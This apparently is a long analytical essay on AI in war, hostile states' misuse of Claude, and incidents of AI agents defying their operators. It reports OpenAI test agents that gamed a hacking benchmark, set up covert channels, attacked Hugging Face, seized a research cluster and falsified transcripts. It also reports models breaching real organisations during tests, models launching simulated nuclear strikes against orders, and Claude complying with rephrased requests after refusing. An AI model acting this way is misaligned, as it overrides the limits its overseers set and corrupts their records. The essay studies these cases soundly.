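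Arquilla, a defence analyst, argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay published in Noema in August 2026, that the advantage did not decide the war. He says that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war on its own, citing Korea and Vietnam, and he thinks AI did not change this in Iran. Small Wars Journal describes a similar argument by an analyst named Schmitt. According to Schmitt, Iran's leadership adapted after the death of Ayatollah Khamenei and kept the Strait of Hormuz closed, and the attackers could only threaten more of the bombing that Iran had already shown it could survive.

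These accounts don't really contradict each other. AI can help an air force hit more targets, but the enemy's government still decides whether to give in. Arquilla thinks AI is much more useful in battle, and gives the example of Ukrainian drones that complete an attack by themselves after Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator.

The war is evidence against the claim that a lead in AI soon lets a country impose its will, especially because Iran had no nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because the United States also had far better aircraft than Iran, and nobody can separate the effect of its AI from that of its aircraft. The war also provides little evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

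On the first day of the campaign, a strike on an Iranian elementary school killed 150 people, including 120 children. Arquilla reports that critics blamed an AI system that used data from before the school opened, about ten years earlier. People approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images. American forces were hitting about 500 targets a day, which left less than three minutes for each. The US Air Force hopes to reach 1,000 an hour, or under four seconds each, which is too fast for a meaningful human check.

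### Accidents in friendly hands

The history of the American and Soviet arsenals doesn't support the idea, suggested by the comparison with North Korea, that nuclear weapons are safe as long as the right governments have them. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. One bomb went through most of its arming steps, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a socket that pierced a missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo, but the warhead didn't go off.

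Errors in warning systems were at least as dangerous. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes the night in September 1983 when a Soviet system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Foreign Affairs article describes two close calls from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, where fighters armed with nuclear weapons were sent to protect it.

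No government wanted any of these events, so replacing a hostile government with a friendly one would not have prevented them. Who owns the weapons still matters, because some armed forces are more careful than others. But the risk also depends on the number of weapons and how quickly their crews must be ready to fire. A country that builds more weapons to stay ahead of an enemy therefore adds to the risk.

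AI could increase the danger of such errors. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing systems could speed up a crisis, overwhelm leaders with information and reinforce their blind spots. In simulated crises, AI models have often used nuclear weapons. Experts at a workshop of the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw considerable room for policies to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, though they thought AI might be useful in some areas.

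Governments reduced the danger of unauthorised use by fitting warheads with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. Klyman and Piliero write that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an enemy's weapons were safer for everyone if nobody could fire them without permission. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI that a country would want its competitors to use too. According to a study in Hatz's review, sharing complicated safety technology takes a good deal of trust, since each side may have to reveal secrets. A lock is also a weaker safeguard for an AI system than for a warhead, because an AI agent can go wrong while an authorised person is using it for an approved task.

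Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, and the test went ahead. Carlsmith's revised estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI is more than 10%, over 30,000 times Compton's limit. That estimate is a personal judgement, because no one can yet calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system the way the physicists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

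## What hostile states have done with AI so far

Much of the public record of what hostile states have done with AI comes from AI companies, which investigate customers who break their rules and publish some of what they find. The fullest account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including Chinese, Russian and Iranian cases and a group developing missiles in Yemen.

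Such cases show that hostile states use AI. How much more dangerous it makes them depends on uplift, meaning how much more they can do with AI than with the other means they have. A spy agency that translates a letter with a chatbot gains little if it already has plenty of translators. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift also depends on the user, because Russian intelligence can use professional hackers instead, while a militia may have only a few self-taught engineers.

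### How researchers measure uplift

The most reliable method of measuring how much AI helps people is to give it to some, withhold it from others and compare the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI developers' usual filters against dangerous questions were off.

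In the main test, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

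Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished and only five without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

AI helps novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But a novice who knows the right answer may still be unable to carry it out by hand. The participants in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

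Trials with novices are a poor guide to what a state's trained scientists could do with AI, and nobody can run such a trial on governments. The closest evidence on professionals is five cases in which Anthropic found working scientists, some of them in state-backed programmes, using Claude for research on dangerous viruses and toxins. The company withheld the names of the countries and laboratories, and doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. In one case, on bird flu, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical because the company's filters had confined the researcher to weak models. In another, a newer model took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.

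Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The scientists in the five cases generally already had training and institutional support. Claude saved them time, but nothing in the report shows that it enabled anyone to make a biological weapon.

### The missile group in northern Yemen

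The case most relevant to the comparison with missiles comes from northern Yemen, where Anthropic found a group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, on three weapons programmes. These were a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Claude did work on guidance software that human engineers would otherwise have done. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

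The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It closed the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

The company identified the group through its own investigations but did not name it. Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* and JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* both infer that it belonged to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls most of northern Yemen. If so, the stated range is less alarming, because the Houthis have already fired ballistic missiles at Israel, more than 1,500 km away, and Iran has supplied them with missiles. Claude might have helped them depend less on Iran, which would matter if a blockade cut off their supplies.

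People disagree about how much Claude helped. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving a missile's software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security expert Schneier (2026) expects more such cases because AI spreads expertise. One of his readers, Clive Robinson, replied that guiding a drone or rocket with a mobile phone is a project for second-year undergraduates, and that free software for it already exists.

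Robinson's comparison fits the small rocket much better than a multi-stage missile. But Anthropic says the people in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and the expertise. Claude therefore probably saved this group some time and the work of a few scarce engineers, and the failed test suggests that this help was not enough.

### Chinese and Russian weapons work

The other five weapons cases in the September report come from China and Russia. The descriptions below are Anthropic's, based on what users typed and on data about their accounts.

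| User | What Claude did | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese defence researcher with links to military research institutes | Helped to build software for jamming radars and ranking air-defence targets | Twelve versions; the user changed the default simulation to 12 targets in Taiwan |
| A Chinese user, probably connected with an arms manufacturer | Drafted and criticised a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and parts of the control software |
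| A Chinese defence intelligence editor who led a team of three | Gathered public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials, including a 23-page report |
| A small team of Russian freelancers | Wrote software for attack drones designed to choose targets, including people, without human approval | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
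| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Found middlemen and drafted letters and tenders for dual-use goods | Price requests and some apparent orders; Anthropic could confirm only some of the customers |

China and Russia had large arms industries long before chatbots existed, and their engineers could have done all this work without AI. AI mainly saved them time. The Chinese proposal needed many rounds of drafting and review, and Claude also acted as a hostile reviewer, so the proposal's author could correct faults before a human expert saw them. The Moscow manager got help with tedious paperwork. His case is also hard to detect, because a price request looks the same whether the goods are for a hospital or a missile.

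The drone team may have gained more, because it was small and seems to have had no arms company backing it. Its members claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this and doesn't consider them part of the Russian state.

### Espionage and the 80% to 90% claim

Early evidence suggested that AI gave spies little extra help. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts belonging to groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help beyond ordinary tools. Google reached a similar judgement about its Gemini model in January 2025. That August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a North Korean employment fraud scheme and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware.

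A more serious case followed within weeks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke into networks and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

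Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. But the share depends on how the work is measured. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to 10 minutes on it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, while a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shortest human times went with the shortest AI times, and the longest with the longest, people supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples. But people also made the decisions that the rest of the work depended on, so measuring by importance would give them a much larger share.

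Some security specialists, including Dan Tentler, doubted the claim, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Security firms usually publish technical traces, such as the addresses an intruder used, so that others can check the account and look for the same intruder. The report on GTG-1002 contains none, and it doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic's September 2026 report does list traces for many of its cases.

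According to the same report on GTG-1002, Claude exaggerated its findings, supplied passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the hacking tools were standard ones that anyone can download. Chinese state hackers had already been breaking into companies and ministries for many years. If Anthropic's account is right, AI mainly let a small staff attack more targets at once.

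By 2026 such automation had gone further. The September report describes a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and altered it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise a tool, but attackers can now adapt faster.

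Microsoft had described the method that Midnight Blizzard used against hotel guests in July 2026, so part of this account has independent support. But the group was among those that needed AI least. In 2020, before any comparable AI model existed, it got into several American government departments through a software update from the company SolarWinds.

An operation in the Chinese city of Changsha is better evidence of uplift, because two of the people involved were undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. Anthropic says one of the group's automated systems found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in network equipment in a single month. But one of the students had interned at a security company, so they weren't beginners. The information the group collected matched the interests of Chinese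 intelligence, but the report doesn't show that any agency gave them orders.

Some of the most striking results came from people without state backing. One French-speaking activist used Claude with stolen access keys to break into at least 14 of 42 organisations, many of them connected with European politics. Anthropic concludes that criminals and activists now have capabilities that once belonged to states. If that is right, AI reduces hostile states' advantage over everyone else, and keeping AI from those states alone would leave much of the danger in place.

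### Surveillance and repression

The evidence that AI adds to a government's power is strongest for surveillance. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that monitors religious groups has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and the Falun Gong movement. Its files recorded anything officials might use to pressure a person.

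In another Chinese case, an operator who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit people to inform on Uyghur soldiers in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated replies as they came in, but refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic assessed with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, and doesn't say whether anyone agreed to inform. China could certainly find an Arabic speaker, but perhaps not for every minor operation.

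Claude's refusals were not reliable. When a user connected with a Chinese municipal security service asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest, Claude refused. When the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". A local state security bureau was satisfied enough with AI to write a manual on using it. The bureau also asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

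Anthropic traced 16 accounts to two units associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, and it used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. The other used Claude to build a browser add-on, disguised as a prayer-time tool, that collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but often wrote surveillance software when the user asked only for the software.

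The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* quotes a comment made to Axios that AI was "automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus" without changing whom governments target. Before they had AI, China and Iran already spied on these communities. But AI lets a small staff watch far more people, so it can harm many whom officials would once have ignored.

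The clearest case of AI increasing a state's capabilities was in Mali, which seldom appears on lists of hostile states. One consultant, using Claude for most of the engineering, built a system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. It can produce a file on any telephone number without the court order that Malian law requires. Mali has far fewer software engineers than China, so without Claude the service would probably have had to buy such a system abroad. The system runs on the service's own computers with its own AI model, so closing the consultant's account did not affect it.

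The label "hostile" is also a poor predictor of who misuses AI. Anthropic linked another operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. The operation ran about 300 fake social media accounts, and its operator used Claude to write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council in the name of apparently independent Sudanese witnesses.

### Propaganda

AI makes propaganda cheaper to write but does not give it an audience. Most of the material Anthropic found in influence campaigns drew little or no genuine interest. The widest genuine reach came through state broadcasters, which already had audiences.

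The most effective example was in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write news scripts in the voice of local journalists for a radio station that Russia's Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. The station broadcast such material daily, and the campaign scored four on the scale. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Researchers at the project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the first tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

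Russian state media also used Claude to prepare articles for Moldova, including false claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. One post that matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and Sandu's party won the election. These facts don't show what effect the wider campaign had. The Russian outlets could have published the same claims without AI by using more writers.

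### Chinese developers

For China, the most valuable gain may be better models of its own. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude without permission, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The accused are companies that compete with Anthropic, not security services, but Chinese soldiers and police would also benefit from stronger Chinese models. Anthropic's report does not measure how much distillation improved each company's models.

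Distillation also sent Chinese and Russian secrets to the United States. According to the report, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Two customers sent sensitive data while thinking they were using a Chinese model. One, probably connected with the Chinese army, submitted camera records of a person under surveillance in Chengdu. The other was working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, and his requests exposed working passwords to a government database.

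### Iran and open-weight models

Besides its surveillance at home, Iran has used AI against foreign targets. Anthropic found one Iranian user compiling handbooks on American warships in the region from public sources, including sailors' names taken from the captions of military photographs. Another user profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Three Iranian propaganda institutions planned campaigns with Claude, and during the 2026 war they attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND. An intelligence service could do all of this without AI, but it would take longer.

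Anthropic could see these users because Claude runs on computers that the company controls. Hamdi Malik argues in The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* that Iran could avoid such monitoring by downloading open-weight models and running them on its own machines. No provider could then see the requests, refuse them or close the account.

The argument is sound, but there is less public evidence that Iran runs models on private computers than that it uses Claude. Anthropic describes models running on private computers in Mali and in the Chinese project that simulated targets in Taiwan, but in none of its Iranian cases. Malik also cites an August 2026 statement by an adviser to the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that the force had orders to prepare for operations far from Iran. The statement is evidence of an intention to attack, but not much evidence of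 what AI would add. Iranian users went to some trouble to use Claude, which is blocked in their country, so in 2026 they probably still found the open-weight models they could run less useful for some tasks.

### What the companies can see

A provider sees only its own users and publishes only the cases it detects. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or build other hacking tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Because this figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, it doesn't show how common malicious use is or how skilled the undetected users were. Anthropic notes that users who openly state a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated.

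The company also cannot see what happens after work leaves its platform. It saw the group in Yemen ask why a rocket had failed, but it did not see the launch. Judging uplift requires knowing whether a stolen file or a finished briefing helped the person who received it, and the company cannot always tell.

Anthropic's rules also affect what its September report on the misuse of Claude includes. The company doesn't serve users in China, Russia or Iran, so even an ordinary researcher there breaks its terms by using Claude. American planners used AI to select bombing targets in Iran, but there is no reason for a report on misuse to count authorised military work. The report would therefore be a poor basis for comparing how hostile and friendly governments behave.

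Anthropic also has reasons to emphasize threats. Frightening cases make its models look capable, and accusations against Chinese competitors support its campaign to keep advanced chips from China. JNS noted that the company was expected to go public later in the year. But it also has reason to play down harm for which customers or courts might blame it. In the report, Anthropic admits some embarrassing failures, such as cases where Claude first refused a request and later complied.

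Outside evidence makes some of the cases more credible. It includes Microsoft's work on the hotel attacks, a tip from OpenAI that led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya, and Google's published findings on distillation by competitors. But other AI companies share many of Anthropic's interests, so support from journalists and researchers, as in the Central African Republic case, is stronger evidence. Anthropic is still the only public source for the missile work in Yemen.

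## When AI systems have acted against the wishes of those who run them

In the cases Anthropic described, people decided what Claude should do, such as writing missile software or profiling dissidents. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the computers of another American company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to and no hostile state was involved. This and several similar incidents can be used to test the claim that AI can be dangerous even when whoever holds it is not hostile.

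### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

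OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow the attack the task required. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and in the process found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack and divided the work among themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others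 ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the rest could learn from the results.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July. Its staff connected the two events the next day, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and realised that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

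### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier. The attack didn't improve their scores.

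Words such as "expected" are shorthand for what a model writes in its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task. That text is useful but incomplete evidence of what produces the model's behaviour. It shows that some agents recognised the limits they were crossing. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and added "Yet goal solution". Another wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, and a third then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes. One agent called the plan malicious and declined to take part, and a reader in the online discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted to honour it.

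Agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator.

The inquiry had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public material from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit they kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account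 for the earlier warnings and for the later intrusion into its own network, though the company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped to check its findings. A reader in the same online discussion wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes without needing the airline's consent.

### Careless operators or disobedient systems

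People who see AI as a tool can explain much of the incident by careless management. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages on a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had also set agents tasks that nobody could do and let them keep trying. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

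In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) likens the break-ins at AI companies to a demonstration of a guided missile that veers off course after launch. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

People who fear autonomous AI think it matters more that the agents crossed limits they had acknowledged in their own notes. OpenAI comes close to this view. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. It called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". One of the investigators went further in the subtitle of a personal post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, warning that this warning shot "might be the last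 one we get".

Poor management explains why the agents had the opportunity to attack Hugging Face, but not why they used it. The agents recorded that their target was out of bounds and continued anyway, which a missile with a faulty guidance system doesn't do. Training is part of the explanation. OpenAI found that agents had probed forbidden areas increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced the habit. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased, which the company attributes to training agents to work in teams. No engineer at OpenAI chose this behaviour, although critics can fairly call the training careless too. People worried about trained systems had predicted this kind of unintended result.

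Better management would probably have prevented this attack. That is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI has more money and expertise than nearly any other developer, and it still did not act on the warnings.

The argument that the danger lies in who controls AI starts from the premise that AI has no aims of its own and does what the people who run it set it to do. The agents' behavior is more or less consistent with the first part of that premise, since they were still trying to pass a test that people had given them. It contradicts the second part, because OpenAI owned the agents, paid for the computers and did not want this behavior. This is a serious problem for people who call loss of control a fiction, but it leaves the position of Amodei and others who take both dangers seriously largely intact.

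The case that autonomous AI would be dangerous in anyone's hands relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might help the group. Carlsmith had to illustrate the idea with a simulated game of hide-and-seek, but this happened on real networks whose owners were trying to keep intruders out. The 700 attackers still count as one case, because most of them used the same model and copied each other's plans. Training had also rewarded similar tricks, so the agents may have been repeating a habit more than working out for themselves that access is useful.

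### Other breaches and how often they happen

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude.

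The careless-operator explanation fits these cases better, because people had set up the tests wrongly. If engineers tell an agent to attack a practice network but mistakenly connect the agent to a real one, it may be doing just what they asked. Amodei's own explanation is faulty training environments, which would also make the company partly responsible.

In Australia, OpenAI agents breached a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia is an American ally and could be expected to accept that the breach was an accident. Officials in Beijing might be slower to accept that explanation if OpenAI's agents breached a Chinese government system.

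Company disclosures are limited as evidence because they describe failures and seldom say how many attempts went well. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably no more than about 6% of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so at most about one run in six included one. That is a high rate for software that people may leave unattended, though a test designed to provoke trouble will find more than ordinary use.

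Even a very low rate matters to a company that runs many agents. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board if it could. The chance that at least one of *n* independent agents does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Number of agents | Chance that at least one sets up a board |
|---|---|
| 122 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 20,000 | 86% |

A developer could test the model 122 times, see nothing wrong, and still almost certainly encounter the problem in large-scale use. Once one agent has set up a board, the others only need to find it.

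### Harmful aims and lasting escape

None of these incidents shows an AI system trying to harm humanity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were after a test score, and the harm to the company was a side effect. Pessimists can reply that they predicted indifference, not hatred, and that the agents' notes seem to show indifference. But a stolen dataset is many steps away from the death of everyone, and the incidents provide no evidence about most of those steps. Carlsmith's fourth premise, for instance, requires more than $1 trillion of damage.

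No system escaped human control for long, either. Many agents stopped on 12 July when their runs ended, and a week later OpenAI began to shut down the remaining test runs. It then locked away the main model's weights. By the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this was not loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents. It failed to do so for about a week because it didn't know what was happening.

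That distinction is only partly reassuring, because an off switch is useless unless somebody knows when to use it. As far as the published findings on their motive show, the agents were also not trying to avoid detection by OpenAI's security staff. A system that did try might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### The Chinese ship

AI can also cause trouble for friendly forces when it follows instructions. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI. Biddle's article in The Intercept drew attention to the episode but relies on CNN for the facts.

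Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote that the intelligence report circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, and placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises the rest of CNN's account:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot.
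2. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, the kind that commanders are used to trusting.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

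All of this comes from anonymous sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one of them said that the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately reply either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and it isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

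There is fair evidence that American forces prepared to stop a Chinese ship because of false intelligence, but much weaker evidence that war was close. CNN described American preparations but no clash with Chinese forces. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required a fight over the ship, then a wider war, then the use of nuclear weapons on a huge scale.

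The chatbot had no goal that conflicted with the analyst's, so the episode provides little evidence about whether autonomous systems seek power. It does count against the idea that AI is safe as long as the right government leads in it. The United States had the AI, wanted accurate intelligence and still came close to a confrontation with a nuclear power through its own mistake. According to one of CNN's sources, AI has also invented facts in other cases inside the American intelligence agencies.

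The American strike on an Iranian school during the same war is harder to classify. Military Times reports that, according to people who had heard the preliminary findings, the outdated data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The military had not yet officially said whether anyone had checked the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's AI work, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

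Nobody has shown that AI caused this mistake, since an old database could have caused it without any AI. But AI may have made such a mistake more likely by producing targets faster than the remaining specialists could check them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some researchers study what AI might do in a war by having language models play national leaders. In a King's College London study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne set three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each round, a model could announce one action and take another, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The study caused alarm because in 95% of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is meant for military targets in the area of fighting. All-out attacks on the enemy's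 homeland were rare.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two earlier experiments. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models make decisions for imaginary countries, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, while a separate model worked out the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones and seldom used nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not make the models safer.

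The differences between these results suggest that they depend heavily on how researchers write the scenario. A model in a game risks nothing, and it has learned from many novels and films in which the missiles are launched. The 95% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. The strikes that models made despite a supervisor's orders are more relevant to control, because a game can at least show whether a model follows an instruction when the scenario pushes it to disobey.

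### Whether people are the likelier cause

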